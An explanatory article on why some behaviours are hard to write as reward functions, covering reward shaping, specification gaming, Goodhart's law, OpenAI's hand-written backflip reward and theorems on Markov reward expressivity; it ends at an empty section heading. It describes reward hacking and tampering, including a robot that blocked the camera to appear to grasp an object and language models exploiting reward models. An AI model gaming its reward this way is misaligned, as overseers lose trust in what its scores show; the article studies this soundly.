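# Why some behaviours are hard to write as a reward function, and how flawed rewards are gamed

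## Reward functions and how an agent is trained on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. Engineers use it to control robots, play games, and adjust the large language models behind chatbots. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. For many tasks, writing this rule is the hard part. Most people can recognise a backflip, but few could write a formula that gives high numbers to backflips and low numbers to everything else. When the formula is slightly wrong, the agent often scores well without doing what its designer wanted.

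### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor, with a charger in cell 5. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the robot's cell number. The robot has two *actions*, left and right. If it moves left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays in cell 1. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

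The *reward* is 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for every other move. This is a *Markov* reward because it depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The *episode*, which is one attempt from start to finish, ends when the robot arrives.

Training pushes up the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually later rewards count for less, by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

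G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the charger gets rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. A robot that takes one step back along the way needs six moves, and its return is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Discounting therefore gives faster routes a higher return, although the reward function contains nothing about time. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and moving left or right from cell 1 would give the same return.

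An agent has to take future rewards into account because the action with the highest immediate reward is often not the best one. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that relays wireless signals to a crowd while its battery runs down. Hovering over the crowd gives the most immediate reward. Flying off to recharge reduces the reward for a while but may still give the higher return, because the drone can't relay signals with a flat battery.

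### What training does

At the start, the policy is close to random. In the corridor, a robot that chooses its moves by coin toss has an average return of about 0.27. One attempt in sixteen goes straight to the charger and has a return of 0.729. In one common family of algorithms, the training program compares each attempt's return with the average, then makes the moves in above-average attempts slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely. An attempt that wanders for twenty moves before reaching the charger has a return of about 0.14, so its moves become slightly less likely.

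This method is crude because it also gives some credit to the pointless step back in the six-move attempt, which beat the average. But attempts with steps back have lower returns on average, so after enough attempts the policy goes right nearly every time. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, and some algorithms first learn to predict the return from each state. Training still makes whatever raised the return more likely.

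Nobody shows the agent a correct move. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers, and it is much of the method's appeal, since the designer doesn't need to know how to do the task. It also means that the designer's intention enters training only through the reward function and the environment in which the agent practises. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "task specification" for the two together, including any helper rewards.

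What an agent learns also depends on its environment. If the simulated corridor had a bug that let the robot jump from cell 1 to cell 5 by pushing against the wall, training would make pushing against the wall more likely, even though the reward function would look correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by a flawed reward, which designers can repair by changing what earns reward, from failures caused by a loosely constrained environment, which they can repair by fixing the bug or enforcing a rule they had taken for granted. The boundary is fuzzy, according to the paper, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

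Even when a reward function has no bugs, the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on a few numbers in it. Bista writes the reward for a network of such drones as a weighted sum, with a term for quality of service minus terms for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. Too much weight on service may lead the drones to waste energy, while too much on energy leads them to save their batteries and serve people badly. If the safety penalties are too weak, the learned policy may break the constraints. The designer has to pick these weights, often with only a rough idea of how many dropped calls should count as much as one collision.

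### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it comes rarely, in this case only on success. This is harmless with five cells, where a coin-tossing robot needs 20 moves on average to reach the charger, but with a hundred cells it needs 9,900. A robot arm with several joints, moving at random, may never finish its task. Until the first success, every attempt returns 0, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

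Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. This makes the reward *dense*, meaning that the agent receives it at most steps. An agent often needs dense rewards to find a distant goal within a practical training budget, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes.

An obvious way to guide the agent along the corridor to the charger, which is on the right, is to give it 1 extra point for every step to the right. But the best policy under this reward is to walk to cell 4, one step short of the charger, and then move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. Reaching the charger ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more points, while a step left loses no points and lets it earn another by stepping right again.

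A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gives a safer way to add helper rewards. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds a helper reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each move from s to s′. If φ is minus the number of cells left to go, it runs from −4 in cell 1 to 0 at the charger. With γ = 0.9, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns a helper reward of 1.1, and the step back earns −0.8. When the helper rewards are discounted and summed, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total for every path from cell 1 is exactly 4, whether the path ends at the charger or goes on for ever. The policies therefore differ only in the reward they earn for arriving.

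| Return with γ = 0.9 | Charger only | Plus 1 per step right | Plus potential-based helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the charger | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| Shuttles between cells 3 and 4 for ever | 0 | 6.16 | 4.00 |

The theorem guarantees that the helper leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives no help if the original reward was wrong.

### True reward and proxy reward

The *true reward* is the objective the designer has in mind, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the function used in training. In the corridor example, the first column of the table is the true reward, and the point-per-step version is a proxy for it. In most real tasks, nobody has written down the true reward, but a person could watch the agent and say whether it did what they meant.

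*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of proxies for language models besides hand-written formulas: a *reward model*, which is a neural network trained to predict human judgements; the verdicts of another AI model; and automatic checks, such as running a piece of code to test whether it works. All three are still proxies. For instance, a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

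*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. Wang and colleagues define it as the proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's ranking of behaviours. They also write the gap as the difference between the two rewards, but ranking seems the better test, because the potential-based column differs from the first column in every entry and still ranks the two behaviours correctly, while the point-per-step column ranks them in the wrong order.

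Misspecification is a relation between two reward functions, and it can have no effect if training never reaches the behaviours that the proxy ranks wrongly. *Specification gaming* is behaviour by an agent that satisfies the stated objective literally without achieving the intended outcome. Examples are the shuttling robot and, from Krakovna and colleagues, a student who copies the homework answers and learns nothing. Reinforcement learning researchers more often call this *reward hacking*. Despite the name, most cases involve no tampering, and the agent only gets a high score under the rules as written. When an agent does interfere with the process that computes or delivers the reward, the term is *reward tampering*, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats as a special case of reward hacking.

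Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list "goal misgeneralization" among the synonymous or closely related terms, but it usually refers to an agent that pursues the wrong goal once it is in use, which can happen even when the reward function was correct.

On the definition above, gaming is not a fault in the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who builds algorithms can take it as a good sign, since the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The same kind of search produced move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in that game. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with the undesirable ones and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. A better algorithm can therefore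 produce worse behaviour, because it finds a loophole that a weaker one may miss when it settles for something close to the intended behaviour.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had long had a name for something similar: Goodhart's law, which holds that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it as a means of control. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, coined it in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law. Central banks had tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest link to national income. The links then broke, and they seemed to break worst for the measures the banks had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on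 only limited observation.

The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is catchier and broader than Goodhart's original. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the name covers several distinct ways in which pursuing a metric can fail, so citing the law doesn't by itself explain a particular failure.

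In reinforcement learning, *optimisation pressure* is how thoroughly training searches for policies with a higher proxy reward. In Goodhart's case, people could change their behaviour in response to the target. Nothing in the corridor responds in this way, but the proxy still fails because the search finds policies that take steps to the right without reaching the charger. Wang and colleagues give a similar account of language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where the score can rise while the quality falls.

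### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how often this happens and why, but none can replace the others. A single worked case, such as the backflip, can show exactly where someone goes wrong in writing a reward, but not how typical the problem is. Proofs cover every reward function of a given type, but rely on idealised assumptions. They can show, for example, that some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true one, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does any harm. Surveys of people who write rewards show ordinary practice, as far as they report it accurately. Case reports, such as the one of a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race, establish that a failure happened. Counting them reveals little about how common failures are,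 because people pass on the striking ones. Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards can isolate a cause, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure it, though the flaw is artificial. Observations of language models cover systems that people really use, but the true reward is rarely written down, so somebody has to judge what counts as gaming. Trials of other ways to state a goal test whether the difficulty lies with hand-written reward functions or with stating goals at all.

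## A worked case: writing a reward for a backflip

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a way to train an agent without a hand-written reward. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. One of their demonstrations was a simulated robot doing backflips. The team also produced a backflip the usual way, by writing a reward function, which they printed in a footnote to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post announcing the work. They also reported how long this took and showed a flip trained from human preferences for comparison, so readers can check the case in detail.

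### Two backflips

The robot, Hopper, exists only in a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot. Three motorised hinges connect these parts, and the standard task is to hop forward.

A person taught the simulated robot to backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. Clips in the robot experiments lasted 1.5 seconds, so 900 pairs add up to 45 minutes of video, roughly 1% of the practice. Christiano and colleagues report that by the end the robot could consistently flip, land upright and flip again.

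OpenAI's team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. The robot they trained on it did backflip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than that of the robot trained from human feedback. OpenAI's post shows an animation of each flip but gives no measurements, such as how often either robot fell.

DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gives the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach the system. But according to the paper, the authors supplied the feedback for the backflip themselves. Non-expert contractors compared clips for most of the standard tasks, such as hopping forward. So the figure of under an hour is for people who knew the algorithm well, and someone unfamiliar with it might need longer.

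### The formula term by term

The hand-written reward for each step is:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

At every step the simulator supplies eleven numbers about the robot's position and motion, called observations, and the agent responds with three motor commands. The formula uses six of the observations and all three commands. The Farama Foundation's list of observations makes it possible to decode them:

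| Term | Meaning | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| backroll | How fast the torso is turning backward, in radians per second | −10 to 10 |
| height | Height of the torso in metres | 1.25 at the start |
| vel_act | Each motor's command times the speed of its hinge, added up over the three hinges | −30 to 30 |
| backslide | How fast the torso is travelling backward, in metres per second | −10 to 10 |

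The ranges follow from the documentation, which gives limits of 10 for the observed speeds and 1 for the motor commands, in either direction. The simulator counts forward travel as positive, so the code negates the forward speed. It also negates the torso's rotation.

The least obvious term is vel_act. A turning force multiplied by a turning speed is power, so the term is positive when a motor pushes a hinge the way it is already moving, which adds energy, and negative when the motor acts as a brake. OpenAI gives no reasons for the terms or weights, but presumably the height term was meant to get the flip off the ground and vel_act to encourage a vigorous push.

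Take backroll on its own first. It is a speed, and speed multiplied by time gives an angle. One step lasts 0.008 seconds, so:

total backward rotation ≈ 0.008 × (backroll₁ + backroll₂ + backroll₃ + …)

A full turn is 2π radians, about 6.28, and adds about 785 to the sum of backroll whether it takes one second or three. A turn quicker than 0.63 seconds adds less because of the cap. Turning forward subtracts as much as turning backward adds, so rocking back and forth would earn nothing, unlike the corridor robot's shuttling. This part of the formula is well made, but it rewards turning backward as far as possible in the time available, 8 seconds in a standard episode. Any other feature of a flip has to come from the bracket or from the physics.

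### What the formula would reward

The following figures are independent arithmetic on the printed formula. OpenAI didn't publish them, and they show what a movement would earn, not anything its robot did. Since backroll adds up to the angle turned, the bracket is in effect the reward for each radian of backward rotation. With backslide at zero, it comes to:

| Imagined moment | Height | vel_act | Reward per radian |
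| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling on the ground, motors idle | 0.3 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Turning in the air, motors idle | 1.5 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Rolling on the ground, motors driving the joints hard | 0.3 | 10 | 2.09 |
| Turning in the air, motors driving the joints hard | 1.5 | 10 | 2.45 |
| At standing height, motors braking very hard | 1.25 | −20 | −0.63 |

Rolling on the ground earns about three quarters as much per radian as turning in mid-air, so a robot that rolled a third faster than it could flip would earn just as much by rolling. OpenAI's robot flipped anyway, probably in part because a long torso on a single leg doesn't roll easily. The same formula would probably make a ball-shaped robot roll. The behaviour a reward produces depends partly on the environment, as it did in the corridor with the buggy wall.

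The weights are also misleading. The weight on vel_act is a third of the weight on height, but height varies by about a metre, while vel_act can vary by up to 60. So thrashing the joints while rolling on the ground earns more reward per radian (2.09) than a calm turn in the air (1.45). This might be one reason the hand-written flip looked less elegant, though OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

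In the last row of the table, the motors brake hard enough to make the bracket negative. Turning forward makes backroll negative too, so the product is positive. A robot turning forward at 5 radians per second would then receive a reward of about 3.1 per step, and one turning backward at the same speed would receive about -3.1. This could hardly last in practice, since braking slows the joints and vel_act returns towards zero. Still, because the formula multiplies two quantities that can both change sign, it can reward front flips under heavy braking, which nobody trying to reward backflips would intend.

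### What the formula leaves out

A flip starts with a jump and ends with a landing, but the formula has no term for either. Height only scales the reward for turning, so a robot that jumps high without rotating gets 0. Landing head first lowers the reward only if it slows the next turn. The formula also ignores posture, except that moving the joints changes vel_act. It doesn't specify when to stop either, so a robot that did one perfect flip and then stood still would score lower than one that kept tumbling. That suited the team's demonstration, a series of flips, but a designer who wanted one flip would need a different function.

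Engineers who later wanted a single flip had to write these things down. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) got a real four-legged robot to do a backflip in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* by dividing it into five stages: stand, sit, jump, air and land. The robot sits on command. The jump stage begins when its body drops below 0.25 metres, the air stage when all its feet have left the ground, and the land stage when the first foot touches down. Each stage has five rewards, for height, velocity, balance, energy and style. Each stage also has limits on things such as body contact and joint torque, and one limit in the jump stage penalises the robot if its rear feet leave the ground before the front ones. Backward rotation, the core of OpenAI's formula, appears in only one of the five rewards and only in two stages, and in the other three stages that reward is for keeping still.

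Kim and colleagues explain why one fixed sum of terms doesn't work well for a backflip. The reward should emphasise jumping at the start and landing later, so the designer would have to change the weights during the movement. Dividing the flip into stages lets the weights change from one stage to the next. It also gives the reward a rough record of what has already happened, which a reward based only on the robot's current position and motion lacks.

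Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar list for a humanoid in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*. It also has five phases, with fourteen reward terms in all. One term concerns a helping force that they applied in simulation and gradually withdrew. Landing, which had no term in the 2017 reward, has a term with a weight of 20 here, while no other term has a weight above 2. The landing term is close to zero unless the robot is almost motionless.

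These comparisons are a little unfair to the 2017 formula. A bad landing does no damage to a simulated stick figure but breaks a real robot, and several of the later terms protect motors or smooth the movement. A longer reward also doesn't necessarily define a flip better. But take-off and landing are part of what anyone means by a flip, and OpenAI's robot had to get them from something other than its reward.

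### Why a flip is easier to recognise than to define

OpenAI describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". One reason is that a person judges a whole movement, while the reward function scores 0.008 seconds of it at a time. A single frame of Hopper upside down in the air could come from a good flip or from a bad fall. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with their own method. On the robot tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. An earlier version of the paper adds that raters took a while to understand the situation in very short clips.

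A viewer also applies criteria that nobody has listed. Someone who sees the robot land on its head will prefer the other clip without having decided how many points to deduct for a bad landing, or how it compares with a low jump. Someone writing a reward function has to decide all of this in advance and in numbers. A reward function has to give scores, and the researchers found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

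Even a two-word criterion can lose something when an engineer turns it into a formula. One of the standard tasks uses a four-legged robot called Ant, whose built-in reward includes a bonus for staying upright. The researchers asked human raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". Training on the raters' choices worked significantly better than training on automatic choices derived from the built-in reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the raters' judgments of uprightness were more useful than the simple hand-written bonus. They did only one run with human raters, so the result is suggestive at best.

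The person comparing clips also has to judge only movements that the robot has actually made. If it starts doing something strange, that will show up in a clip and the person can reject it. A hand-written function has to give sensible scores to every movement that training might reach, including ones its author never imagined, such as a front flip while braking.

It is tempting to add that the viewer sees a picture while the function gets only sensor readings. There is some truth in this. None of Hopper's eleven observations reports whether the foot is touching the ground, so anyone writing a landing term would have to work it out from the height and the joint angles. But the reward model that taught the elegant flip was also a function of the current observation and action. It scored single steps, just as the formula did. The sensor readings therefore seem to contain enough information for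 a good backflip reward, and the hard part is finding the right function of them. OpenAI's formula has three adjustable weights besides the fixed 1. The reward model averaged several small neural networks, each with two layers of 64 units, which for Hopper comes to about 5,000 adjustable numbers apiece. Nobody could set those by hand. (The networks kept changing during training, so it isn't certain that any one version would have taught the flip from scratch.)

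People who judge a behaviour by watching it can also miss things. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces, and the researchers removed those penalties because a person watching a video can't see forces. In another of their experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A viewer's approval is therefore also a proxy, but it is a fairly good one for a backflip because most of what matters is visible.

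### Episode endings as unwritten instructions

OpenAI's formula won't produce a backflip under the default settings of today's standard version of Hopper. An episode ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction, so every attempt at a flip would end almost as soon as it began. The designer has to switch this rule off, but OpenAI doesn't mention that in the footnote offering the formula as a way to replicate the flip.

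The rule exists because it helps with the usual task: it avoids simulating a robot that is lying on the floor, and it gives the agent information about the goal. Suppose that every step earns 1 point regardless of what the robot does. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 100 steps has a return of about 63, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps has a return of about 100. The reward function contains no information about balance, but the agent will learn to balance because it earns no more points after a fall.

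Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much this can matter in imitation learning, where a network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its moves resemble the expert's. As a check, they fixed an untrained discriminator to give the same output for every move, so the reward was a positive constant and carried no information about hopping. Hopper still scored about 1,000 on its normal task, roughly a third of the expert's score. The normal task gives 1 point for every step in which the robot hasn't fallen, up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that had learned only to stand still would score about the same.

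The effect of a rule for ending episodes depends on the sign of the reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that 1 point per step alive is enough for a high score in the video game Breakout, where surviving and scoring go together, and that with negative rewards the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and imitating experts, says that for some common test problems a reward-learning algorithm needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. The ending rule supplies the rest of the information about the task. By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train certain reward-learning algorithms on episodes of varying length.

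Christiano and colleagues removed such endings because they wanted to know what an agent could learn from human comparisons alone, and an episode that stops when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad. In the robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn like any other part of the reward. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when the game was over. They write in an appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this leaves human feedback as the agent's "only guidance about what it ought to do", apart from whatever the environment encodes.

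Other designers deliberately use the rules for ending an episode to guide behaviour. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to push itself along on a rolling board without any human movements to copy. Besides eleven reward terms, they used eight task-specific conditions for ending an episode. For example, the episode stops if the foot on the board moves more than 5 centimetres, or if the robot puts both feet on the board or crouches too low. The rules were meant to block shortcuts to the reward. In three training runs, the robot learned to push the board at an average of 0.27 metres per second, and its episodes lasted about half of the 20 seconds allowed.

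One reward term encouraged the robot to keep its pushing foot near the ground. It was meant to help with balance early in training, but it also favoured a low, shuffling style. Soenessardien and colleagues didn't test the endings one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. But the eleven reward terms alone leave out a good part of what the designers asked for.

### The written reward did work

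OpenAI did write a reward function for the backflip, which is the obvious objection to using it as an example of a behaviour that is hard to specify. The formula is one line long and took two hours to write, and the robot flipped. Some descriptions of the case overlook this. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), the writer Brian Christian said of the backflip that "we can't operationalise it", meaning that nobody can turn it into something measurable. One version of the paper makes nearly the same claim, that it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for such behaviours. The version in the conference proceedings calls them "hard-to-specify", which is more accurate.

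The objection is right that the backflip example doesn't show that a reward was impossible to write. The example could still suggest that human comparisons take less time and produce a better backflip, but the evidence for both claims is thin. Writing the formula took two hours and giving the comparisons took less than one, which is a modest difference. Those figures leave out the work of building the comparison method, though later users don't have to repeat it. They also ignore that anyone can read a formula and that it needs no person on hand while the agent trains. And the team might have written a better formula with a third hour.

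The only evidence of the backflip's quality is the team's opinion of one motion by one robot. The team had developed the winning method and picked the clips that trained the robot, so it had spent 70 hours learning to produce motions they preferred. In one sense this is fair, because the true reward was what the team wanted to see. But we don't know whether a stranger would have preferred the same flip, and OpenAI reports no blind comparison.

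Other groups have at least repeated the learned flip. *PEBBLE* (2021) taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) got a double backflip from 1,032 preferences, which took only 34 minutes to collect because each judgement covered a group of clips. *PEBBLE* also reports a loss of quality that is easier to check than elegance. Under a hand-written reward, a two-legged robot called Walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it used both legs.

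Aerial loops aren't so simple to reward either, though in the same interview Christian called a helicopter's loop-the-loop "pretty simple" because a couple of dozen parameters describe the aircraft. Hopper has only eleven observations, so the number of parameters can't be what makes a backflip harder. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) compared a hand-shaped reward with a person's choices in 1,000 pairs of drone flights. Leaving out 76 ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give about 50%. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reward rather than to careless labelling. An inconsistent annotator would also lower the figure, but a policy trained on human choices flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone, so the choices can't have been mostly noise.

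## Theory: what a reward function can express

A behaviour can be hard to write as a reward function for three reasons. There may be no reward function that makes it the best policy. There may be one that nobody can write down. Or the reward may take only a single line to write, but an agent would earn it so rarely that it would learn nothing. Proofs can settle much of the question of whether a suitable reward function exists, and they have produced a safe way to make sparse rewards easier to learn from. They are less useful for determining what a person can write.

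### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Much reinforcement learning research assumes this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it one of the field's dogmas, but concedes that the word hardly fits, because the hypothesis was originally meant to organise people's thinking about goals.

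In one sense the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal for some reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives such a function, which assigns 0 to the action the policy would choose and −1 to any other. The policy's return is then 0, and a policy that ever does something else gets less. So if some fixed rule for moving the joints produces a good backflip, some reward function makes that backflip optimal.

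But this reward only restates the policy, so a designer who could write it would already have the policy and wouldn't need to train anything.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) accepts that a designer can encode any behaviour in this way, and goes further by conjecturing that simple rewards in rich environments are enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned good openings and how to balance attack and defence without a specific reward for either. Go suits this approach because the result is easy to check, even though good play is hard to describe. With a backflip, the behaviour itself is the goal, so there is no separate result to check.

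For vaguer goals, Silver and colleagues allow a person to supply the reward, for instance by occasionally inspecting a kitchen that a robot is supposed to keep clean. They think this could cover "I'll know it when I see it" goals. If so, a backflip isn't a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, but the hypothesis gives no reason to think that anybody can write its reward function.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

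A task can be more than a single chosen behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to an agent, Bob, only through a reward function. They consider three things she might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all equally good and all better than the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may be partial, so that she can call some great and some terrible and have no opinion about the others
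- a ranking of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, so that she can ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty

For each of these, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. To make it concrete, imagine a night-watch robot that walks back and forth between a hall and a kitchen, with its lamp on or off in each. Its owner wants the lamp on in at least one of the rooms and doesn't care which, or whether it is on in both. Three of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable. A Markov reward assigns one number to each combination of room and lamp setting:

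| Lamp in hall, lamp in kitchen | Reward per round trip | With 1 point per lit room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On, on | hall_on + kitchen_on | 2 |
| On, off | hall_on + kitchen_off | 1 |
| Off, on | hall_off + kitchen_on | 1 |
| Off, off | hall_off + kitchen_off | 0 |

If "on, on" and "on, off" are to earn the same, kitchen_on must equal kitchen_off. If "on, on" and "off, on" are to earn the same, hall_on must equal hall_off. But then the lamp makes no difference anywhere, and a robot that walks around in the dark earns as much as the others. Making three policies equally good forces the fourth to be equally good too. (Discounting multiplies the kitchen's rewards by γ, which doesn't affect the argument.)

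Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker criterion, under which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, though the acceptable ones need not score equally. The last column of the table meets this criterion, but a fully trained robot will always light both rooms, a preference the owner never had.

If the owner wants the lamp on in *exactly* one room, no reward function can meet even the weaker criterion. "On, off" and "off, on" together earn all four rewards in the table, and so do "on, on" and "off, off". The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones. A more natural task, crossing a grid by picking any direction and keeping to it, has the same problem. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is any zigzag that goes north in some cells and east in others.

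These failures also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose, so we can learn little about robots from the shares.

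The theorem is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. An owner who wants exactly one lit room can choose the hall and reward the robot for lighting it and keeping the kitchen dark. The robot will then behave acceptably. The reward omits only the fact that lighting the kitchen instead would have been just as good, which matters if, say, the hall lamp is broken.

Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment usually doesn't find the best one. A reward that is right about the best policy but wrong about the rest may then lead to a bad result. This seems the right standard for a robot learning to flip, since nobody knows what the best flip under a given formula would look like, and the robot will end up with a different one.

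### What the hypothesis assumes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four of the conditions these preferences must meet come from standard expected utility theory. The preferences must compare any two options, must not run in a circle, and must satisfy independence and continuity, which are two requirements for treating probabilities consistently.

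Those four conditions guarantee a number u for each history, such that better histories (and gambles with a better average) get higher numbers. The reward for a step can then simply be the amount by which it raises u. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, there has to be a fifth condition, which makes u break up step by step:

u(a step, then a future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

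Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. This means that putting the same step in front of two possible futures can weaken or erase the preference between them, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The owner's preference for exactly one lit room violates the fifth condition, because whether the owner wants the kitchen lit depends on whether the hall was lit. Abel and colleagues gave another counterexample, in which the task depends on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reasonably set it aside because the policies it distinguishes produce identical histories.

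### Why a single flip needs memory

Suppose a robot is told to "turn 360 degrees between take-off and landing". Just after landing, it looks the same whether it turned all the way round or only hopped. A Markov reward can still encourage turning, because the return adds up the rotation, as it did with the hand-written backflip formula. But it can't specify exactly one flip. If the robot lands in the pose it started from, it is back in the same state, so a second flip is worth exactly as much as the first, and the best policy is either to keep flipping or never to start.

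This also breaks the fifth condition, because flipping is better than standing still until the first flip is done, and worse afterwards. A policy that depends only on the current state couldn't carry out the instruction anyway, because it would choose the same action before and after the flip. One solution is to end the episode at the landing, which puts part of the instruction into the environment.

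The more general fix is to add memory to the state. For the flip, the state would only need to record how far the robot has turned since take-off and whether it has completed its flip. Some simulators already count a joint's angle past 360 degrees, but the angle at take-off still has to be stored. With this memory, the reward is Markov again and simple to write, with 1 point for landing upright after the first full turn and 0 for everything else. The five stages that Kim and colleagues used for their four-legged robot were a coarse form of this memory.

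To use memory, the designer has to know in advance which facts will matter, and the robot needs a way to detect them, such as a sensor for when its foot leaves the ground. The agent must also have access to the memory, or situations that look identical to it will earn different rewards for no apparent reason. Memory also gives the agent more to learn. For example, if the memory counts rotation in quarter turns and includes a marker for "finished", there are up to five versions of every pose.

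That is manageable, but remembering the whole history isn't. With only two possible observations and two actions, there are 4 combinations at each step and more than a trillion different histories after 20 steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

### Risk, limits and competing aims

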